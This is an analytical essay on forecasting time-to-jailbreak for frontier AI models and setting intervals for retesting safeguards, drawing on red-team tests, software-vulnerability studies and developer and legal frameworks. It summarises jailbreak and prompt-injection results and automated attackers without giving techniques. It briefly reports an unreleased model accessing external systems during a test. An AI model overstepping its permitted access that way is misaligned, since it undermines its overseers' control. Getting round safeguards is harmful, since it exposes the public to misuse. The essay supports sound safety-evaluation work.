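The conditions of the demonstration could also bias the estimate. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed any flaws. Both conditions made the system easier to break. On the other hand, the demonstration covered only chemical weapons, and some attackers may be more skilled than the participants.

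The forecast depends just as much on what counts as a find. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on GPT-5's launch, quotes a test in which 19 red-teamers with biology doctorates reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours, or one every 8.2 hours. OpenAI judged that only three of the reports contained information of practical use for making a biological weapon, or one every 127 hours, and said its monitor would have blocked all three. At 500 attacker hours a day, the mean wait would be about 24 minutes for any reported jailbreak and six hours for a useful one. The test gives only a lower limit on the mean wait for a useful jailbreak that also gets past the monitor.

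### Why the hazard changes

The number of attacker hours per day probably falls after launch week, as people move on to newer models. Suppose it starts at 500 and halves every week, for a total of about 5,000 hours. If the safeguard is equally strong, still allowing an average of one find per 3,700 hours, the median wait for the first find rises from 5.1 days to 7.2, and there is a 26% chance that nobody ever breaks the model.

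The hazard per hour can change too, falling as developers fix easy weaknesses and rising as attackers learn. GPT-5's results on a prompt-injection benchmark, also quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, suggest that attackers can learn within a few attempts. A single attempt succeeded 6% of the time. Ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once in 46% of cases, but the measured figure was 56.8%. Some attacks and tasks must be harder than others, which would normally push the figure below 46%, so later attempts were probably better than earlier ones.

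Because methods carry over between models, a new release's hazard may be highest on the first day, when people try everything they already have.

AI systems that search for attacks make past rates even less reliable. In August 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an automated attacker that trains by playing against a defender and improves with more computing power. It is strongest at prompt injection. With such tools, the effort against a model depends on attackers' budgets as well as on how many skilled people are interested. Developers can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses first, so the overall effect could be to raise or lower the hazard.

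### Evidence from older software

Security researchers have argued for two decades about whether the flaws in a program run out. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla found no clear sign that they do. He could not rule out, from his data, that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. If so, finding and repairing flaws does little to make the software safer.

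Ozment and Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006), which covered 7.5 years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it. They found that 62% of the flaws had been there since the start of the study, and they found strong statistical evidence that the rate at which these older flaws were reported fell over time. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became less vulnerable with age, though today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

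A falling number of reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. Neuhaus and Plattner's *Software Security Economics* (2012) studied 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and smaller sets for two Apache programs. For Mozilla, the number of repairs rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. This supports measuring both software and AI security against effort instead of dates.

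New software often has few disclosed flaws at first. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues examined the time between a version's release and the disclosure of its fourth flaw. They called the early lull the "honeymoon effect" and linked it to attackers' unfamiliarity with the new product.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, measured how long individual software flaws stay secret. It used data on more than 200 zero-day flaws from 2002 to 2016, meaning flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. It defined a flaw's longevity as the time it remains undiscovered and undisclosed to the public. According to Federal Times, 40% of the flaws were still unknown to the public, so RAND's data were also censored.

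The secret software flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that a quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5. A constant hazard with the same average would put those two points at 2.0 and 9.6 years. A constant hazard is therefore a fair approximation for these flaws, though somewhat more of them were short-lived than it predicts.

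Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's dataset was small and possibly unusual. It also notes that RAND counted flaws becoming public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about other governments finding them in secret. The public record of jailbreaks also misses those found in secret.

RAND's 6.9 years is the average time before a single secret flaw becomes public. In a product with many flaws, the first becomes public much sooner. If there are 100 and each becomes public at that average rate, the first will do so after about 25 days. The closest equivalent for AI is how long a privately held jailbreak keeps working before the developer closes it, but nobody has measured this across a large set of jailbreaks.

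Phone jailbreaks are a closer match to a model's time to first jailbreak. TechSpot's *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch* describes a tool released in August 2026 that removes Apple's restrictions from an iPhone. On iOS 26, it works only with the first two versions and only on phones with two older generations of chip. Someone typically claimed a jailbreak of a major AI model within days of its release, but many of those claims rest on a few screenshots, while the phone tool is a complete, public and reusable method.

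### Where the software comparison breaks down

The studies of OpenBSD and Firefox followed code that stayed in use for years while developers removed its flaws. But a developer may replace a frontier model after only a few months, perhaps before fixing enough weaknesses to make new ones noticeably rarer.

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by finding and correcting the faulty lines of code. A jailbreak usually can't be traced to particular lines, so the developer trains the model or a classifier on examples and hopes the training also works against variations.

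The honeymoon effect is probably weak for ordinary jailbreaks. Attackers write to every model in natural language, and old techniques worked on Grok 4 and gpt-oss from the start. New classifiers may still get a short honeymoon. For example, Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its jailbreak to Fable 5's classifiers.

A company that hosts its AI model has an advantage over many software companies because it can see attacks, ban the attackers and change the safeguards for everyone at once, without waiting for customers to install an update.

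### Writing a question that resolves cleanly

"Will the next big model be jailbroken soon after release?" is too vague to be a good forecasting question, because two honest people could see the same events and answer it differently. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that attackers had bypassed the model's cyber restrictions "within days", while Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The vague question would resolve Yes by Schneier's account, but a question about universal jailbreaks would resolve No by Anthropic's.

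A better question specifies five things:

| Part | Example for an imaginary Model X |
|---|---|
| Clock | Starts when any paying customer can use Model X, and stops when a judge publishes a confirmation |
| Domain | Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities |
| Threshold | One technique obtains forbidden help on at least 30 of 40 listed requests, with all production safeguards on |
| Judge | The developer, the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
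| Deadline | 90 days after the clock starts |

The question also needs rules for awkward cases. It should exclude jailbreaks that testers reported before release and state what happens if the developer withdraws the model. If no judge has published anything by the deadline, the question resolves No. This would show only that nobody confirmed a jailbreak, so forecasters are partly predicting how willing the judges will be to publish. To avoid this, the organiser could hire a red team in advance, give it a fixed number of hours on a fixed date and ask forecasters whether it will succeed.

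Public forecasts of when a model will be jailbroken are rare, and the known examples show why the wording matters. Manifold, a prediction-market site, had a market on whether the hacker Pliny would jailbreak GPT-5 on launch day. According to *GPT-5s Are Alive*, traders took several hours to settle on "obviously yes". The post doesn't give the market's final resolution, but it quotes Pliny joking, a day after the launch, about his jailbroken copies of GPT-5. This is strong evidence of a quick jailbreak, but the jailbreak may have come too late to count as launch day.

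Another Manifold market, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024), followed a prediction by Davidad, a programme director at a British research agency, that jailbreaks would be a solved problem by the end of 2024. It would resolve Yes if three respected experts publicly said the problem was solved, and the market's creator, John David Pressman, would judge who counted as an expert. One trader pointed out that Pressman and Davidad were both on the list of possible experts and both held Yes shares, and Pressman offered to sell his. In December 2024, traders put the chance of Yes at 4%. The prediction was wrong in practice, whatever the market's formal outcome, because attackers kept breaking leading models throughout 2025.

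Traders in that market also had trouble deciding when to start timing and what counted as secure. Someone had reportedly jailbroken a model called Cygnet within 24 hours of its release, but one trader said the person had already had access for weeks. Others asked whether a model should count as secure if it also refused harmless requests, such as explaining how to grow roses.

*OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, avoided most of these difficulties by specifying a judge, a threshold and a deadline. It asked whether OpenAI would report a system with a pre-safeguard cybersecurity rating of Medium or higher by December 31, 2025, and it resolved Yes. The question concerned capability rather than jailbreaks, but a question about safeguards could use the same format.

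Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast how often the model would produce forbidden content by having it answer the last turn of past ChatGPT conversations. It predicted about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. When OpenAI ran the same simulation for GPT-5.5, the results typically differed from that model's real rates by a factor of 1.2. OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its method too much. The approach works because next month's ordinary conversations resemble last month's. Attackers deliberately change what they do, so a forecast of jailbreaks is unlikely to be as accurate.

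### Base rates

A forecaster can start from how often similar events have happened. The table applies the methods above to the public record up to December 5, 2026. The estimates for public claims use the eight releases with a dated claim and the four dated releases without one.

| Event | Record | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public claim of any jailbreak within 2 days | 5 of 12 releases | 42% | 15–72% |
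| Public claim within a week | 6 of 12 releases | 50% | 21–79% |
| Public claim within 60 days | Kaplan–Meier estimate from 12 releases | 69% | 42–92% |
| Working method widely available within a week | Two rough cases, Grok 4 and Fable 5 | Too little data | – |
| Confirmed universal jailbreak in a guarded domain within 90 days | None in about 420 days of public access to four models | About 10% | 0–47% |

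The ranges account only for chance variation, so the real uncertainty is larger. For public claims, the forecast depends mostly on how the question is worded. If it counts only claims that a news site has dated and reported, the recent run of models without one is a reason to forecast below 50% for the first week. If any social media post counts, 90% would be reasonable for a model that is open to everyone, because it is still fairly easy to get models to answer ordinary harmful requests and hackers like to announce their successes.

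Forecasts should also change as a model goes longer without a claim. Survival in this record is 42% after two weeks and 31% after 60 days, so a model with no claim in its first two weeks has about a 75% chance (0.31/0.42) of reaching day 60 without one. Its chance of a claim by day 60 is then about 25%, down from 69% at release.

The estimate for universal jailbreaks combines Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The upper limit comes from the rule of three, applied to days instead of hours. The 10% comes from a common convention that counts zero observed events as half an event. If a competent tester verified the universal jailbreak that Pliny claimed for Fable 5 in July, the estimate would rise from 10% to a little over 25%.

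The base rate of successful jailbreaks is much higher for expert testers with inside access. Davies said in 2025 that his team at the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. Fable 5 is a partial exception, since the institute had found no universal jailbreak by launch. A forecaster should therefore treat such a team's success, given enough weeks, as far more likely than the public hearing of a confirmed universal jailbreak in the same period.

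## How often to evaluate again

Developers can also use a decay rate to decide when to repeat a test. If a safeguard is likely to fail within weeks, a test result that is several months old is little evidence that it still works. Most current rules tie new tests to new models or a reporting calendar, not to decay rates. They cover retesting a model's capabilities in much more detail than retesting its safeguards.

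### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly available models, including their capabilities and how well their safeguards work. The information may be up to 30 days old when the report is published, so it can be seven months old before the next report replaces it.

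Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new jailbreak doesn't trigger either requirement. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence for "continually assessing" jailbreaks, but it doesn't say how often it will do these assessments. It promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, but warns that it can't guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting.

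Anthropic must track noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in a Risk Report and disclose them, generally in the next report. It could therefore loosen a classifier months before the public reads an assessment of how that affects risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), also voluntary, calls for OpenAI to measure dangerous capabilities while it builds a model and again at each deployment the framework covers. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release. Because OpenAI expected to release models more often, it planned to rely on tests that scale easily and to check them with periodic "deeper dives".

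A new capability result can change which safeguards a model needs. In September 2026, further tests led OpenAI to place GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards than "High". The framework that defines these levels may also change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal test.

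Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a clearer schedule for testing capabilities. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the February 2025 version, it promised to update the safety case for safeguards through red-teaming after release, but set no deadline.

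### What the law adds

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a report, including a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law sets no timetable for repeating test attacks on an existing model's safeguards. Developers probably don't have to report a jailbreak to the state if it has caused no serious harm.

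The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to setting a timetable. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A signatory must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if something such as new tools, further training or a serious incident materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

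A signatory can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. But an evaluation of the model's safeguards can go out of date even if the model stays the same. A serious new jailbreak could still require an early update, though the signatory is the first to judge whether it is serious enough.

Companies may keep their legal duties separate from their broader promises. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's SB 53 and the EU code, and left practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate documents. A regulator may therefore be unable to enforce everything in the better-known voluntary frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the greater transparency of Anthropic's Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on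 self-reporting.

| Rule | Status | Retesting capabilities | Retesting safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Voluntary | Report every 3–6 months, and sooner for significantly more capable models | "Continually", with no interval |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Voluntary | During development and at each covered deployment | Sufficient safeguards before release at "High" |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 and 2025 | Voluntary | First version aimed for every 3 months of fine-tuning or sixfold rise in effective compute | Red-teaming after release, with no deadline |
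| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Voluntary to sign, with binding law behind it | Updated report at least every 6 months, with exceptions | Part of the same report |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Report with each new or substantially modified model | No separate timetable |

### The interval for a chosen level of risk

A developer could instead choose how much risk of an unnoticed break it will accept. Suppose a test today shows that a safeguard works, and that its daily hazard rate is a constant λ. The chance that someone breaks it within T days is 1 − exp(−λT). To keep that chance below p, the developer must test again after at most

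T = −ln(1 − p) / λ.

For a safeguard with a 30-day half-life, the decay rate λ is 0.69/30, or about 0.023 per day. If the acceptable risk p is 10%, the interval T between tests is about 4.6 days. The risk reaches 10% on the last day before the next test and averages about 5% over the interval.

| Half-life | Longest interval for a 10% risk | Longest interval for a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.1 days | 2.9 days |
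| 30 days | 4.6 days | 12 days |
| 180 days | 27 days | 75 days |
| 2 years | 111 days | 303 days |

A six-month interval keeps the risk below 10% only if the half-life is at least 3.3 years. Many frontier models don't stay on the market that long.

The public record allows a rough estimate of λ for a universal jailbreak in a heavily guarded domain. For a 10% risk, the base-rate estimate from about 420 days of public access gives an interval of about 89 days, and the upper limit on the rate gives 15 days. Both intervals are probably too long, because they are based on confirmed public jailbreaks and the developer also needs to worry about secret ones.

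For narrow jailbreaks, the formula gives an interval of about a day, since someone publicly claimed one within a week for half of the releases in the record. Daily expert testing would be a poor use of money here. A developer can instead assume that somebody has a narrow jailbreak and concentrate on limiting what it unlocks.

### The cheapest interval

The choice of 10% is arbitrary, and a developer might prefer to compare costs. Let c be the cost of a test and h the cost of each day that a break goes unnoticed. Testing every T days costs c/T a day. If λT is small, a break occurs in an interval with probability of about λT and lasts T/2 days on average before the next test finds it. The expected daily cost is therefore about

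c/T + hλT/2.

Testing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c / (λh)).

With c = $50,000, h = $20,000 and the same 30-day half-life, the cheapest interval is about 15 days. Tests and unnoticed breaks then each cost about $3,400 a day. The formula is slightly off here because λT is not very small, and an exact calculation gives about 17 days.

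If a developer tests every 15 days, the chance of a break before the next test is 29%, nearly three times the 10% limit in the earlier example. A developer that tests every 4.6 days is in effect assuming that each day a break goes unnoticed costs about $208,000.

The value of h is the hardest to defend. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a broken safeguard has a one-in-ten-million chance each day of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected cost is $20,000 a day, as in the example. If the chance is one in a million, h rises to $200,000 and the cheapest interval falls to 4.7 days. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to choose between the two estimates. Much of the cost would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that counts only its own losses will test too rarely.

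The square root somewhat reduces the effect of errors in estimating h. If the developer underestimates h by a factor of four, it tests half as often as it should.

### When a test misses the break

Both formulas assume that λ is constant, that every test detects any existing break, and that the developer repairs it at once. Slow repair increases the loss from each break but hardly changes the best interval between tests, whereas poor detection has a much larger effect.

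Let d be the share of existing breaks that each test finds, and let s = exp(−λT) be the chance that a working safeguard survives the interval. If each test's misses are independent, the chance of an unnoticed break just before a test settles at

(1 − s) / (1 − (1 − d)s).

If the developer tests every 4.6 days and d = 0.5, this is about 18% instead of 10%. The developer would have to test every 2.3 days to get back to 10%.

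Repeated evaluations often miss the same problems. If a fixed list of attacks lacks the method a criminal is using, running the list every day won't reveal that method. A changing set of attacks run once a month could easily find more.

Breaks are also hard to detect when a safeguard is strong. If experts need 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, a 50-hour retest will find one only about 5% of the time, even if a criminal has already found one. For such a safeguard, monitoring real use and paying people to report jailbreaks may work better than repeating a short red-teaming campaign.

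### Dates, events and continuous attack

Fixed evaluation dates are easy for outsiders to check, since anyone can see that a quarterly report is late. They work badly when the system changes between dates. A company that tests on the first day of each quarter and loosens a classifier the next day could leave the new version untested for almost three months.

Event triggers avoid that delay. A re-evaluation trigger is an event or date that obliges a developer to test a model again, and the ways in which results expire suggest four useful events:

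- When somebody publishes a new attack method, the developer tries it, with variations, on every model in service.
- When the developer changes a model, a classifier or the classifier's written rules, it reruns old attacks and lets red-teamers adapt to the new version.
- When a model gets new tools or a new kind of access, the developer repeats both the capability tests and the safeguard tests with those tools switched on.
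- When a capability rating rises, the developer checks whether the existing safeguards are still strong enough.

Such a rule would have required Anthropic to run new jailbreak tests when it gave Fable 5 a narrower biology classifier in August 2026, with the results due before the change reached customers. Event triggers work only if the developer knows about the event. A criminal may keep a method secret, so a developer also needs some tests that run whether or not an event triggers them.

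Automated attacks can fill part of that gap because each run is cheap. If a run costs $500 instead of $50,000, the cheapest interval in the example falls from 15 days to 1.5. OpenAI runs them continuously for GPT-5.6. Continuous runs would probably catch many regressions and variations on known attacks, but they are less reliable at finding entirely new kinds of attack. A developer that also uses the same automated attacker to train its safeguards may miss most of the weaknesses that the attacker is bad at finding.

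A standing bounty brings in people with different ideas, and the developer pays mostly when they succeed. But if a bounty produces no reports for a month, the safeguards may be strong or the participants may have lost interest. Anthropic aims to make its own red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. If it succeeds, it will be less dependent on outsiders' interest, but the public will have to rely more on Anthropic's account of its own tests.

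If safeguard results had expiry dates, a company that didn't test again could no longer cite an expired result as evidence about the current system. A system card might say, "Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours; valid for 90 days or until the classifier changes." At present, an old result usually stays on the company's website and looks as reliable as it did on release day. None of the rules in the table puts an expiry date on an individual safeguard result.

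An expiry date alone wouldn't make anyone safer, because a company could keep selling the model after its safety evidence expired. Customers or regulators would have to enforce the date, for example by limiting the most dangerous functions to vetted users until the company tests again. The date would also need to reflect how long the safeguards are likely to last. Ninety days fits the central estimate for universal jailbreaks in guarded domains, but it would be far too long for a safeguard with a 30-day half-life.

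For a heavily guarded model, the most sensible combination is probably daily automated attacks, immediate tests after a trigger, and an expert campaign about every three months. The three-month interval is based on a small and incomplete record, so a developer should shorten it if its monitoring or bounties turn up serious jailbreaks more often than expected.

### The case against frequent testing

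Anthropic's original policy called for comprehensive evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and said the delay had given its teams time to improve the tests. It then extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements from further training, or a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had led its teams to evaluate often at the expense of thoroughness and better methods.

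This is good evidence that a deadline can make testing worse. But Anthropic's schedule was for comprehensive capability evaluations, in which testers try to get the best possible performance from a model. Replaying a new jailbreak takes much less work. A developer can run quick safeguard tests often and thorough ones rarely, similar to how OpenAI planned to combine scalable tests with more in-depth ones.

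GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow, but it worries that others will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. For repeat evaluations, a longer interval that a company keeps to is more useful than a shorter one that it misses. Outsiders can check whether a company is keeping to its interval only if it publishes the dates of its tests.

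Skilled testers are also scarce. If ten models each needed two days of testing by an expert team every 4.6 days, the work would occupy more than four teams every day of the year. Those teams would have no time to develop new attacks, which is much of what makes them valuable.

Screening models with cheap tests would reduce the burden of evaluating them again. FAR.AI suggests that a shared minimum standard could help governments direct limited testing budgets to the models and domains that most need scrutiny. If a model fails against public techniques, its developer knows what to repair, and experts can spend their time on models that pass. Giving testers lasting access would also save time. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access"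 to its models. Testers who already know a system shouldn't have to start from nothing each time, though working inside a company could make them less independent.

Overfitting is the hardest objection to answer. Any set of attacks ages as developers train against it, and frequent testing speeds this up.

Testers can keep an evaluation useful for longer by reserving some attacks for scoring only and regularly replacing most of them, while leaving a few unchanged so that results can be compared over time. FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks from its leaderboard. Overfitting to a real attack still has some benefit, because it makes the model safer against that attack.

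### Holding a release until the safeguards improve

All of these schedules assume that the model is already on sale. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Johnson quotes his explanation that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Eadicicco (2026) also reported the pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

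Johnson's article conflates the release pause with a separate decision to delay training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on that decision. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. The release pause has no set end date and lasts until Anthropic has improved the classifiers.

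According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months.

Delaying a model's release to make its safeguards last longer can reduce the cost of retesting. If the safeguards have a 30-day half-life, keeping the chance that they have failed since the last test below 10% takes 80 tests a year, or $4 million at $50,000 each. If an extra month of work doubled the half-life, the developer would need half as many tests and save $2 million a year. A month without sales of a leading model would probably cost far more than that. The possibility of irreversible harm is a stronger reason to delay.

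A hold works only if somebody can tell when to end it. Amodei's explanation gives no score or number of attack hours that would show the classifiers are ready. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports letting governments block releases but thinks the current science of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls unavoidable. Anthropic could make its own decision easier to check by publishing the standard before the next round of tests. Otherwise, outsiders won't know whether the classifiers improved or the company lowered its requirements.

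Lifland also estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate doesn't apply to the release pause, which is meant to keep a capable model away from people who would misuse it. But the pause offers that protection only until other companies release similar models.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power, because a pause rewards companies for building safer technology. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how to slow AI development, and neither approach would keep existing models' test results up to date. Anthropic's release pause applies to new frontier models,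 while attackers can keep looking for jailbreaks in the models it already sells.
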